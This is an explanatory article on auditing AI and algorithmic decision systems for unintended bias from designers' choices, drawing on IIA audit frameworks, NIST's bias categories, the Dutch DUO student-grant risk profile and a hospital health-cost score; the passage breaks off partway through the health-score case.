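# Auditing AI systems for unintended bias from human design choices, and testing results against their original purpose

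## What is an audit for unintended bias in an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination of that system against stated criteria, with documented findings. An audit for unintended bias looks for results consistently skewed against some people or kinds of case because of choices the system's designers made without intending that effect. Designers choose what a system predicts, which records go into it and when somebody acts on its output, and any of these choices can introduce bias. The auditor does not have to prove a motive, because the evidence is in the results and the designers' documents.

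In 2017, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside the organisations they examine, addressed the problem in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for its members. The paper set out a framework for finding unintended bias, testing whether a system's results match its original objective, and judging whether people can understand a complex system.

Auditors use "criteria" and "finding" in a strict sense. In *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, a work programme from the Spanish branch of the institute, Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues define criteria as the specification of the desired state of whatever is under review. A finding is the determination that a gap exists between that state and the actual one. An auditor therefore needs an agreed standard to make a finding about a system, and without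 one can offer only an opinion.

### From past records to a decision

Many of the systems that auditors examine are predictive models. For example, a bank may want to know which loan applicants will fail to repay. Its analysts gather the records of, say, 10,000 past loans. Each record holds features, which are facts the bank knew when it made the loan, such as the borrower's income, existing debts and years in the same job. Each record also holds what happened afterwards, for instance whether the borrower missed three payments within two years. That outcome is the target variable, which the analysts train the model to predict. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the bank cares about, which is whether a person is able and willing to repay.

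Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes of the old loans as closely as possible. The slides for *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, an IIA Kazakhstan webinar for auditors, introduce this as supervised learning, in which an organisation extracts relationships between features and target from past cases with known outcomes, then applies them to new cases. Scoring bank customers is a standard use.

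When a new applicant applies for a loan, the bank enters her features and the model returns a score, perhaps 0.12, meaning an estimated 12 percent chance that she will miss the payments. Somebody has to choose a cut-off for refusing loans. The cut-off at which a deployed system triggers a decision is called its operating point. If turning away a customer who would have repaid costs the bank $1,000 in lost profit, and lending to one who defaults costs it $9,000, then for an applicant with score *s*, lending has an expected loss of 9,000*s* and refusal an expected loss of 1,000(1 − *s*). Refusal has the lower expected loss when *s* is above 0.10, so the bank refuses her. If a default cost only $4,000, the cut-off would be 0.20 and she would get the loan, even though the model was identical. The calculation leaves out any harm to the applicant from being refused, unless somebody decides to include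 it.

### Bias and unequal outcomes

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Reva Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 1270, provides the most widely used classification of biases in AI. It divides them into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary procedures of institutions, which can favour some groups over others even when everyone involved is only following the rules. For example, a bank that for decades opened branches only in some districts will have few records of borrowers from the others. Statistical and computational bias is systematic error in the data or the calculation, typically because the sample does not represent the people to whom the model will apply. Every lender has a version of this problem, because it knows how its borrowers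 repaid but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking. A developer may assume that the most convenient column in the database is the natural thing to predict, and a loan officer may accept a score without reading the applicant's file.

These categories overlap. The bank's old policy on branches is a systemic bias, but it also causes a statistical one by leaving a gap in the sample. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy, because adding more records can fix a thin sample but can't correct for an unfair practice that the records accurately describe. Schwartz and colleagues drew the categories together as an iceberg, with statistical bias at the visible tip because technical work has concentrated there.

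The IIA uses the word "bias" more loosely in the 2018 guide that completed its series on AI. In one of its examples of algorithmic bias, a lender rates a mortgage customer as low risk after years of punctual payment, although the loan has depended on tax benefits that are about to expire. The lender's model would fail to predict the coming spike in defaults. This forecasting error is bias only in the statistical sense, because no social group is treated worse than another. The same passage mentions software for predicting future offenders that showed bias, where the concern is plainly about race. An auditor has to establish which meaning the criteria use before testing.

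An unequal outcome may or may not be the result of bias. Suppose that the bank approves 70 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another. Calling this gap bias is a claim about its cause. The second group may carry more debt on average, and debt may predict missed payments equally well for everyone. Many people would then accept the gap as legitimate, though others would not, since the debts may themselves result from past unfairness. Or the gap may be an artefact of the bank recording late payments more strictly in some branches than in others. Equal approval rates can also hide bias, if members of one group are better payers and the bank holds them to a stricter standard.

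Tortosa Illana and colleagues write that if women have defaulted more often in a lender's records, the credit model will be biased and could recommend fewer loans to women. But the records alone do not establish this bias. If the lender used to give women smaller loans on worse terms, the defaults partly reflect those terms, and a model that treats them as a trait of the borrowers is wrong. If the terms were the same, the model may be describing a real difference, and the question is whether a lender ought to act on it. Statistical accuracy does not settle that question, because the law restricts the use of sex and other protected attributes. The auditor has to find out which of these situations applies to the bank, and a table of approval rates is not enough to determine that.

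### The framework of the Institute of Internal Auditors

The framework addresses all this under "the human factor". The IIA reasons that because people write algorithms, human error and bias, intentional or not, will affect how the algorithms perform. The auditor therefore considers whether the organisation identifies and manages the risk of unintended bias in design; whether it has effectively tested that results reflect the original objective; whether the technology can be transparent, given its complexity; and whether people use the output legally, ethically and responsibly. In 2017 the IIA treated the "black box", a system whose inner workings its users cannot see or follow, as a separate component, but a year later it moved this under the human factor.

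The 2018 guide turns these concerns into procedures, the two most important of which address bias and the black box. To test for bias, the auditor compares the actual results of the AI activity with the intended results, which the IIA equates with the activity's strategic objectives. If they differ, the auditor should "determine if bias is the cause." For the black box, the auditor interviews the people responsible for the system's outcomes to verify that they understand and could explain its underlying algorithms and mechanisms. The auditor also checks the organisation's policies and processes to confirm that it has identified those mechanisms.

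These instructions lack a list of groups to compare, a size at which a variance matters and a method for deciding its cause. A deeper fault is that the procedure catches bias only when the bias causes the overall result to miss its objective. Suppose the bank's strategic objective was to keep defaults below 3 percent, and they come in at 2.8 percent. Intended and actual results agree, so the auditor has no variance to explain, even if the bank reached its figure by turning away many reliable borrowers in one part of the city. The procedure also raises false alarms, because a recession can push defaults to 5 percent even when the designers' choices played no part.

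Interviews also have a weakness, because they examine people rather than the system. A manager can give a fluent but wrong account, and the engineers behind a very complex model may truthfully say that nobody can trace how it arrived at a given score. An interview does, however, reveal whether anyone in the organisation has tried to find out.

The IIA offered the procedures as examples and told auditors to adapt them to the organisation. Some years later, in the Spanish programme, Tortosa Illana and colleagues repeated the comparison for bias almost unchanged. They added a review of the system's objectives at the design stage and a check that the organisation has a procedure for spotting bias in historical data. Their more useful steps appear under other headings. In these, the auditor examines the rates of false positives and false negatives, looks up how often the organisation has tested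 for bias and which biases recur, and independently repeats a randomly chosen past run of the model to see whether the output matches.

The institute has since revised the framework. In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution Part 2*, a review the institute published in August 2023, Dennis (2023) judged the 2017 version "largely relevant and useful" after six years. By 4 January 2024, the institute's Dutch affiliate had announced a new four-part edition in *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (IIA Netherlands, 2024), and the version now on the institute's website is dated September 2024. The IIA's 2024 framework replaces the old components with three domains: governance, management and internal audit. It defines transparency as the ability to understand a system's purpose easily and in simple terms, and explainability as the ability to explain its mechanics, calculations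 or results. On bias, it has auditors ask how the organisation tests the AI before implementation and how it tests afterwards. The second question is a useful addition because the population a model is used on can come to differ from the one its makers tested it on. Auditors must still work out what a good answer would look like.

The IIA has also lowered its promise. In 2018 its stated objective was assurance that outcomes are "free from unintended biases", which no finite set of tests could deliver. In 2024 it said that internal auditors could probably give only limited assurance about AI, because the technology is complex and changes quickly. However, the IIA's web summary of the 2024 edition uses the term "reasonable assurance", which is stronger in auditing and means a high but not absolute probability that controls work. The newest additions are the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*,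 four members-only questionnaires about how boards, audit committees, managers and risk staff deal with AI. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described them in August 2026 as a recent addition. Judging by their descriptions, they cover oversight and risk management, and none tests a model's results.

### Who carries out the audit

A first-party audit is one that an organisation carries out on itself. The Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes how the auditors can still be separate from the people whose work they check. Managers who build and run the system form the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal audit the third. A governing body such as the board oversees management and relies on internal audit's reports. To maintain this separation in practice, the IIA wants internal auditors to advise on AI projects from the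 beginning but forbids them to own or be responsible for the implementation. Similarly, auditors may advise on how to set performance metrics but must not set them. Even so, an auditor who recommended a metric will find it awkward to criticise it later. The IIA now also suggests giving internal audit a seat on the organisation's AI leadership team, on condition that the arrangement protects internal audit's independence.

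In a second-party audit, the organisation, or somebody who funds it, hires the auditor. The contract can give the auditor access to code and data, but it can also limit what the auditor may examine and publish. A third-party auditor, such as a journalist or an academic, has no contract and is more independent, but often has only black-box access. This means the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, but can't see the code, the data or the internal workings. Because more independence tends to come with less access, readers can weigh an audit's findings more easily if they know which the auditor had more of.

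### The stages of an audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, is the best-known early account of what an internal auditor does from start to finish. It draws on industries with a longer history of audits, including aerospace and medical devices, and divides the work into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An internal team can do all of this before launch, when the design is easier to change, while outsiders usually have to wait until the system is in use.

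Scoping defines the subject of the audit. For the bank's loan model, the auditors would review why the bank wants the model and what effect it intends, confirm which principles the bank has committed to, and consider who could be harmed. Raji and colleagues include an ethical review of the use and an assessment of its social impact in this stage. The auditors also establish the audit's criteria here, drawing largely on the organisation's own declared principles, so the audit will be vague if those principles are.

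In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who helped build the system and who knows what. They interview the people involved and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a system could fail and ranks them by likelihood and severity. The interviews have a clearer purpose here than in the IIA's procedure, because the auditors use them to decide where to look next.

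Artifact collection means gathering the documents that the builders should have produced while developing the system. In machine learning, these typically include a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what it contains, and a model card, which records what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. The bank's datasheet should show that the sample excludes every applicant the bank refused. Auditors can also learn from missing documents. If nobody recorded why the target was three missed payments rather than six, they learn something about how the bank made that decision.

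The auditors start testing the system only at this point, and they concentrate on the failures they ranked as most serious. They may feed it difficult or hostile inputs, or compare its errors across groups. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the expectations set during scoping, complete the risk analysis and work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They also write a summary report and compile a design history file, a practice from the medical device industry that keeps the design and audit records together. They may recommend not launching the system.

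Raji and colleagues illustrated their audit process with invented clients, one of whom wanted a smile detector for photo booths and another a tool for screening reports of child abuse. Their paper therefore describes how to conduct an audit but does not show that such audits catch bias. It does supply much of what the IIA's two procedures lack, most importantly an order of work in which the auditors establish the system's purpose and likely harms before anyone looks at a result.

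## Where do designers' own judgements enter an AI system?

Designers' judgements enter an AI system at every stage, from choosing the problem it should solve to deciding who acts on its output. Schwartz and colleagues point out that bias can enter on purpose, by accident or only once the system is in use. An auditor therefore needs to know where somebody had a choice, what they chose and why.

### The main design decisions

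Designers begin by framing the problem. A bank that worries about defaults could ask which applicants will fail to repay, or what repayment schedule each applicant could manage. Suppose one ethnic group does most of the seasonal work in a region, and seasonal workers often miss payments in winter. If the bank asks the first question, it will turn away many of these workers, although they could have borrowed on a different schedule.

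Designers next choose the target variable. The bank in the loan example defined default as three missed payments within two years. Under that definition, a woman who misses three payments during maternity leave and later catches up has defaulted, and a model that learns from such cases may overestimate the risk of lending to women like her. A badly chosen target can also prevent the system from achieving its original purpose.

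People then collect the data, often from the organisation's own incomplete records. Labelling the data adds more judgements. Bank staff who mark customers' letters about late payments as credible or not may find fluent writers more convincing, which would disadvantage customers writing in a second language. Companies that pay people to rate chatbot answers face a similar problem.

Designers also choose which features a model uses and how to encode them as numbers. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that a model Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud scored women, young people and parents as more suspicious. Some of the model's variables concerned the languages people spoke. Encoding can do harm even when the feature is sensible. If a bank codes every foreign diploma as "other", a surgeon and a hairdresser who both trained abroad receive the same value. According to *The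 Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), standardising pictures, a routine step in image recognition, can suppress details that are critical for certain groups.

Large datasets have gaps, and someone has to decide whether to delete the incomplete records, fill in a typical value or treat "missing" as its own category. If a bank training a credit model deletes everyone without a credit history, young people and recent immigrants largely disappear from the data, and the model has little basis for scoring them.

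Designers who choose a model by its overall accuracy can hurt a small group, because errors on that group barely affect the average. Suppose that 95 percent of applicants belong to group A and 5 percent to group B. One model is right for 90 percent of A and 60 percent of B, which makes it 88.5 percent accurate overall. Another is right for 88 percent of each group. A team that compares only overall accuracy will pick the first.

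The cut-off depends on how serious the designers think each kind of error is, but its effect also depends on the quality of the data. If the bank has few records of immigrants, the model may give nearly all of them a score close to the average, say 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.10, the bank refuses almost all of them, including those who would have repaid. With a cut-off of 0.13, it accepts almost all of them.

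Finally, somebody decides who acts on the score and how much freedom they have to depart from it. If loan officers can overrule the model, they may do so more often for applicants who are confident enough to argue. The bank's decisions can then be biased even if the scores are not.

| Design decision | Record an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem | The proposal that launched the system, with the alternatives its owners considered and rejected |
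| Target variable | The exact definition, the reasons for it and the name of whoever approved it |
| Collecting and labelling data | The datasheet, the instructions to labellers and how often two labellers agreed on the same case |
| Features and encoding | A list of features with the source of each, the reason for including it and any known correlation with protected attributes |
| Missing values | A count of gaps by field and by group, and the rule for handling them |
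| Model | Results for every candidate model, by group as well as overall |
| Cut-off | The costs the designers assumed for each kind of error, and a dated log of changes |
| Who acts on the output | Working instructions for staff, and a log of cases in which they overruled the system |

These records show what people decided, but measuring how much each decision mattered requires separate tests. If there are no records, auditors have to reconstruct the decisions from interviews and surviving documents, as they did at the Dutch student-finance agency.

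### The Dutch student-finance agency

The Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO) pays student grants in the Netherlands. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, which in 2024 came to about €297 a month in vocational education, compared with €91 for those living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the larger grant while living with their parents. The profile used fixed rules rather than machine learning. According to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an investigation that DUO commissioned from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, the rules had three criteria: type of education, age, and the distance between the student's registered address and the parents' address.

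Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the full scoring table. The formula was:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The adjustment added points for certain discrepancies in the student's recorded ages. A score of 60 to 79 meant high risk, and 80 or above meant very high risk. For example, a 23-year-old living three kilometres from her parents received 55 points for age and distance. With no adjustment, her final score was 66 (high risk) if she was in the two lower levels of vocational education and 44 (medium risk) if she was at university.

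The officials also had to decide how to treat missing values. If DUO did not know the distance, it gave the student zero points and therefore a score of zero. In 2014 it classed 34,050 students, about one in seven, as "unknown risk" and gave those cases low priority, so its treatment of missing data spared many students from checks.

The criteria rested on little evidence. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), they came from a workshop in March 2010, where officials from the education ministry, DUO, municipalities and other agencies exchanged ideas. DUO tried the profile at 80 addresses, adjusted it and then ran larger pilots. Inspectors found misuse at 28 percent of 1,000 addresses in 2010 and, with a revised profile, at 41 percent of 2,000 addresses in 2011. The minister concluded that the profile appeared adequate, without comparing either figure with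 the rate in a random sample. *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), which the ministry later commissioned from the consultancy PwC, drew on 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents. It found that the designers had relied on practical experience, and it found no risk analysis behind the profile and no formal validation by an expert.

DUO had reasoned that younger students and those in vocational education live away from home less often, which made their claims more suspect. Amnesty International objects that a group's tendency to live at home is no indication of how likely it is to cheat. That objection is too strong, because the tendency can affect what share of the group's claims are false. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 students, and in each group 2 percent of those living at home falsely claim the larger grant. If 800 students in the first group live at home, they make 16 false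 claims and the 200 who have left make honest ones, so about 7 percent of the group's claims are false. If only 400 live at home in the second group, there are 8 false claims and 600 honest ones, so about 1 percent are false. DUO's hypothesis was reasonable, but it assumed that students at home were equally likely to cheat across groups, and neither investigation found that DUO had tested this.

DUO could have tested its criteria against the random samples it checked in 2014 and 2017, which covered 387 and 293 students. When Algorithm Audit did so, it found too little evidence that age was related to misuse. Misuse differed significantly by type of education in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance was linked to misuse more consistently, mainly when it was very short or very long. These results are only weak evidence against using age and type of education, because only about 14 students in the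 first sample (3.6 percent) and 11 in the second (3.8 percent) had misused the grant. With so few cases, the test could easily miss a modest difference between types of education, and Algorithm Audit acknowledged that a larger sample might change the result. Still, an agency that wants to treat students differently needs evidence for doing so. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that type of education had not been a justified criterion.

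DUO established misuse in 38.9 percent of the cases it selected in 2014 and 35.3 percent in 2019, about ten times the rate in the random samples. Some of these findings were probably wrong, because the law let DUO revoke a grant on a low standard of proof. The higher rate among selected cases also does not justify the education factor, because distance and the choices of DUO's staff may account for most of the difference.

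Those staff chose which students to visit at home. They had instructions to look for students who lived near their parents or with relatives, and to leave out those in student housing. Distance therefore counted twice. Algorithm Audit calculated that, in 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a home visit was 8.3 times the average. PwC found that nobody could reproduce the staff's selections.

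Measuring the effect on ethnic minorities was harder because DUO did not record students' origins. As a proxy, PwC used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It divided the majority's chance of selection by the minority's and, following the US four-fifths rule, counted a result below 0.8 as bias. PwC concluded that bias was very likely, but a neighbourhood is only a rough guide to a person's background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* provided better evidence in May 2024, using data from the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands.

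Amnesty International reports from this second study that students with a non-European migration background made up 22 percent of grant recipients in 2014 but 36 percent of those at high or very high risk. The education factor helps to explain the gap, since these students were 63 percent of recipients in the lowest levels of vocational education and 13 percent at university. Staff then widened the gap, as high-risk students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to receive a home visit as those with a Dutch background.

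Algorithm Audit found no sign of deliberate discrimination. DUO had missed the problem partly because it checked the profile's inputs and not its results. After a scandal over childcare benefits, officials asked whether the profile used race or nationality, found that it did not and concluded that it could not discriminate. DUO also had warnings from outside. In 2020, when writing to a student, it accidentally revealed the email addresses of 28 others, and he noticed that nearly all of them had non-Dutch surnames. When his lawyer raised the possibility of bias, DUO replied that its criteria were objective.

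Journalists made the matter public in June 2023. Lawyers had told them that 367 of 376 clients in disputes with DUO had a migration background, though this figure covered only students who had hired those lawyers. The minister stopped the profiling and switched to random checks. The government apologised in March 2024. That November it promised to reverse every decision that had relied on the system, under a compensation plan that Holstege and colleagues put at €61 million. It acknowledged that some of the money would go to people who had deliberately misused the grant.

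A state commission has since criticised the original framing. It found that DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives to the algorithm and advised the government to check people at random or check everyone, as reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks would remove the bias in selection, but by DUO's figures they would take about ten times as many home visits to find the same amount of misuse.

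### Biased data or biased programmers?

DUO's officials wrote the rules, so the bias could not have come from training data. In machine learning, bias from designers' choices mixes with bias from the data. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, separated the two with an experiment on about 400 engineers. Each engineer built a model to predict people's maths test scores from biographical facts, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

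The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received biased training data, which the conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes as a "dataset of convenience" of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. The second received a representative sample. The third received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Within every group, the researchers also randomly varied the incentives for good performance. They compared the predictions with the real scores and ran a counterfactual test, in which each model scored pairs of people who differed only in gender.

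Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with the representative sample made less biased predictions, and about a third of this improvement came from their greater effort and stronger response to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. However, men's errors were more likely to coincide with other men's, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy. VentureBeat confused these two findings in its headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, although the article said that individuals were about equally biased whatever their gender or ethnicity.

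The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variability rather than their bias. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real teams. About four-fifths of the participants did the task as graded homework for a machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers calculated the benefit of mixing genders by averaging models that individuals had built, so they did not observe colleagues arguing or deferring to a manager. Only about 5 percent of participants were Black or Latino, so they also had little chance of detecting a difference for those groups.

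More fundamentally, the experiment is limited because the researchers made most of the design decisions themselves. They framed the problem, chose the target variable and supplied the data, which left the engineers little room to introduce bias. The share of bias that came from the data also depends on how skewed the researchers' sample was. In a company, somebody has to choose the dataset, so what looks like bias from the data may come from that person's judgement. The experiment gives auditors good reason to examine the data early, but it does little to support accepting a diverse team or a training session on bias as a safeguard.

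### Errors of thinking

Writers on AI bias often blame poor design decisions on familiar errors of thinking, but the direct evidence for this is uneven. Maghool and Ceravolo, for instance, list confirmation bias in a catalogue of 30 examples, which they selected to illustrate different patterns. Auditors can therefore use the catalogue to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often designers make each mistake.

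Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits one's expectations, has the best support. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested it on people applying for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants completed a coding task in which a simple mistake led, at random, to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were 20 percent more likely to detect the mistake if the result was unexpected. Checking harder after a surprise is sensible, since a surprise is some evidence of a mistake, but mistakes with unsurprising results are then more likely to go unnoticed. If a bank's analysts expect many defaults in a poor district, for example, they may overlook a bug that inflates the number. The applicants were not building AI systems, so the effect may differ in size among people who are.

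DUO's designers judged the profile partly by whether it seemed logical to them, based on their feeling and experience. A check like this tends to pass any assumption the designers share. But the surviving records cannot establish that confirmation bias, or prejudice among the staff who chose homes to visit, caused the biased results. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), Statistics Netherlands cautioned that its figures did not show what officials thought, since instructions such as leaving out student housing could also produce bias.

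Designers plausibly prefer data that are easy to get, but this is mostly an assumption. Cowgill and colleagues showed how convenient data can affect a model, but they assigned the data to the engineers, so their experiment cannot show what the engineers would have chosen. All three of DUO's criteria came from records the government already held, which fits the assumption, but cost or privacy law could explain it equally well. Auditors can ask which other datasets the team considered, why it rejected them, and whether anyone checked the results that looked right.

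## How does an auditor establish what the system was meant to do?

After listing the designers' decisions, an auditor needs to know what those decisions were supposed to achieve. A system's original purpose is the real-world result its owners commissioned it to produce, such as fewer bad loans or better care for very sick patients. People can easily confuse this purpose with the task the designers gave the model, such as predicting missed payments. To get from the task to the purpose, an auditor can ask what the organisation would do with a perfect prediction and what it hoped would improve as a result.

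### Reconstructing the purpose

The business case usually contains the clearest statement of the system's purpose, because its writers had to name a problem and a benefit to persuade a board to spend money. Procurement papers show what the buyer asked a supplier for, which can differ from what the buyer agreed to pay for in the contract. For a public body, the law that grants its powers also limits the purposes it may pursue. Design documents are the best evidence of what the team built. Interviews can fill gaps and explain why people made a choice, but people forget and have reputations to protect.

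In the United States, an auditor can compare a hiring model with the duties in a job analysis, which is a study of the work itself, instead of relying on a manager's idea of a good candidate. A society of workplace psychologists told the EEOC, the agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, that federal guidelines from 1978 require some form of job analysis to determine what a hiring test should measure.

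In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the board that coordinates the European Union's privacy regulators, Galdon Clavell (2023) asks auditors to look for evidence that the system's owner documented its intended purpose in both quantitative and qualitative terms. If the system replaced an older method, the auditor also looks for the reasons for the change. These reasons can be more informative than a general statement of aims because they show what the owner thought was wrong with the old method.

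The documents may conflict. Suppose the board of the bank in the loan example approved its model to lend to more first-time borrowers without raising defaults. The contract, however, pays the supplier a bonus if defaults fall, which the supplier can earn by refusing first-time borrowers. The design document defines success as accuracy in predicting three missed payments and does not mention first-time borrowers. A sensible auditor starts with the law, because a purpose the bank had no right to pursue cannot serve as a standard. The board's paper comes next, because the board had the authority to commission the system. The contract and the design document then show how the bank departed from its purpose, which is itself a finding. If two statements have equal authority, the auditor can ask the owners to rank them before anyone sees the results, or test the system against both.

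When the owner cannot produce a standard document, such as an impact assessment or a data-sharing agreement, Galdon Clavell's checklist has the auditor record the justification for its absence. The auditor can also separately interview the people who commissioned, built and used the system, so that they do not settle on a shared account.

Inferring a missing purpose from what the system does makes the test circular, because any system achieves a purpose derived from its own behaviour. Behaviour can reveal which objective the system serves in practice, but the auditor still needs separate evidence that the owners wanted that objective.

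A statement of purpose written after the results were known is weak evidence of what the system was meant to do. If the bank's model fails to reduce defaults but reaches decisions within minutes, a manager may sincerely remember speed as the point of the project. The auditor should check the document's date and version history and compare it with records from the time, such as meeting minutes, budgets and the figures managers asked to see each month. Purposes can also change legitimately. If the board formally adopted speed as an aim in the second year, the auditor can test the first year against the old purpose and later years against the new one.

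### From a purpose to a criterion

Testing a system against a purpose such as "protect children from harm" requires deciding which children, what harm and by when. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) sketched a series of questions for making such decisions. One of their examples is a US child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

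The owners first describe the decision and what would count as success. In the sample answer, a decision not to investigate succeeds when the child is not at risk of harm or neglect. The owners then imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and write down what they would ask it. For the hotline, they would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

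No database contains the oracle's answer, so the owners list the outcomes their records do contain and work out where each one differs from it. One option is whether somebody reports the family again within six months. But people report families where there is no harm, and harm can continue without a report. Coston and colleagues add that poor families and families of colour are more likely to face a repeat report, whatever the true risk. Another option is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years, but the agency observes this only for reports it investigates.

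The agency's own actions also affect the outcome. Suppose 30 percent of children in certain cases would come to harm if nobody stepped in, and investigation and support reduce this to 10 percent. If the agency has always investigated these cases, its records show a risk of 10 percent. A model trained on the records will rank these children below others whose real risk is 15 percent, and staff who follow the ranking will withdraw help from families who benefited from it. The criterion therefore has to be what would happen if the agency took no action. Estimating this is difficult because it usually requires data on everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

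The auditor can then write a criterion with a population, an outcome, a period, a comparison and a threshold. For the hotline, the criterion might be that fewer than 2 percent of the children in uninvestigated reports need medical treatment for abuse or neglect within a year, and that this rate is no higher than when staff worked without the model. The owners should set the threshold before seeing the results. Coston and colleagues call their questions a skeleton that still needs feedback from practitioners, so auditors should use them as prompts rather than as a proven method.

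### Constructs, proxies and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to algorithms. Researchers have to infer these things, called constructs, from quantities they can observe. For example, they might infer health need from medical records and teaching quality from test scores. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness come from mismatches between a construct and its measurement.

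They introduce the problem with height. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th measurement is

*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*

where *εₙ* is the error. Random errors cancel out over many measurements, so the average approaches *h*. Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. A researcher who averaged a million profiles would still overestimate the difference between the sexes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to judge other systems' output, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

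A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teaching quality one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A measure must be reasonably reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a measure can be consistently wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity. The table below applies them to one of their examples, a score that US hospitals use to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest health needs, and the score's designers use medical costs as a proxy for need.

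| Property | Question about the health score |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does a patient whose health has not changed get a similar score next month? |
| Face validity | Do the patients with the highest scores look seriously ill to their doctors? |
| Content validity | Does cost cover everything the hospital means by need, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with an established measure of need, such as a full assessment by a nurse? |
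| Discriminant validity | Does the score partly track something else, such as how easily a patient can get to a clinic? |
| Predictive validity | Is the score related to aspects of health that the designers did not build into it, such as blood pressure? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does the score reproduce what researchers already know, for instance that poorer people have worse health on average? |
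| Consequential validity | What happens to patients because the hospital uses the score, and is that acceptable? |

A bad measure can pass some of these tests. Face validity is useful mainly for ruling measures out, since a plausible score may still be wrong. Convergent validity can mislead if both measures have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that tools for predicting reoffending would probably produce similar scores if they all used arrests as a proxy for crime, but this would not show that any of them measured crime.

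Predictive validity differs from the accuracy that developers normally report. A developer who trains a model to predict cost will check it against the costs of patients who were not in the training data. To test predictive validity, an auditor needs an outcome other than the one the model was trained to predict. Coston and colleagues cite research on a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries, which is some evidence that removal is a reasonable proxy for harm.

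Validity is a matter of degree, so an auditor has to build a case from several kinds of evidence. However, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, says that construct validity receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

### A health score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these health scores at a large academic hospital. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished but, unusually for outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, target variable and scores, as well as the patients' later health. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

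The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

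Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at equal scores. But the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who tested the score only as a prediction of cost would have found little racial bias.

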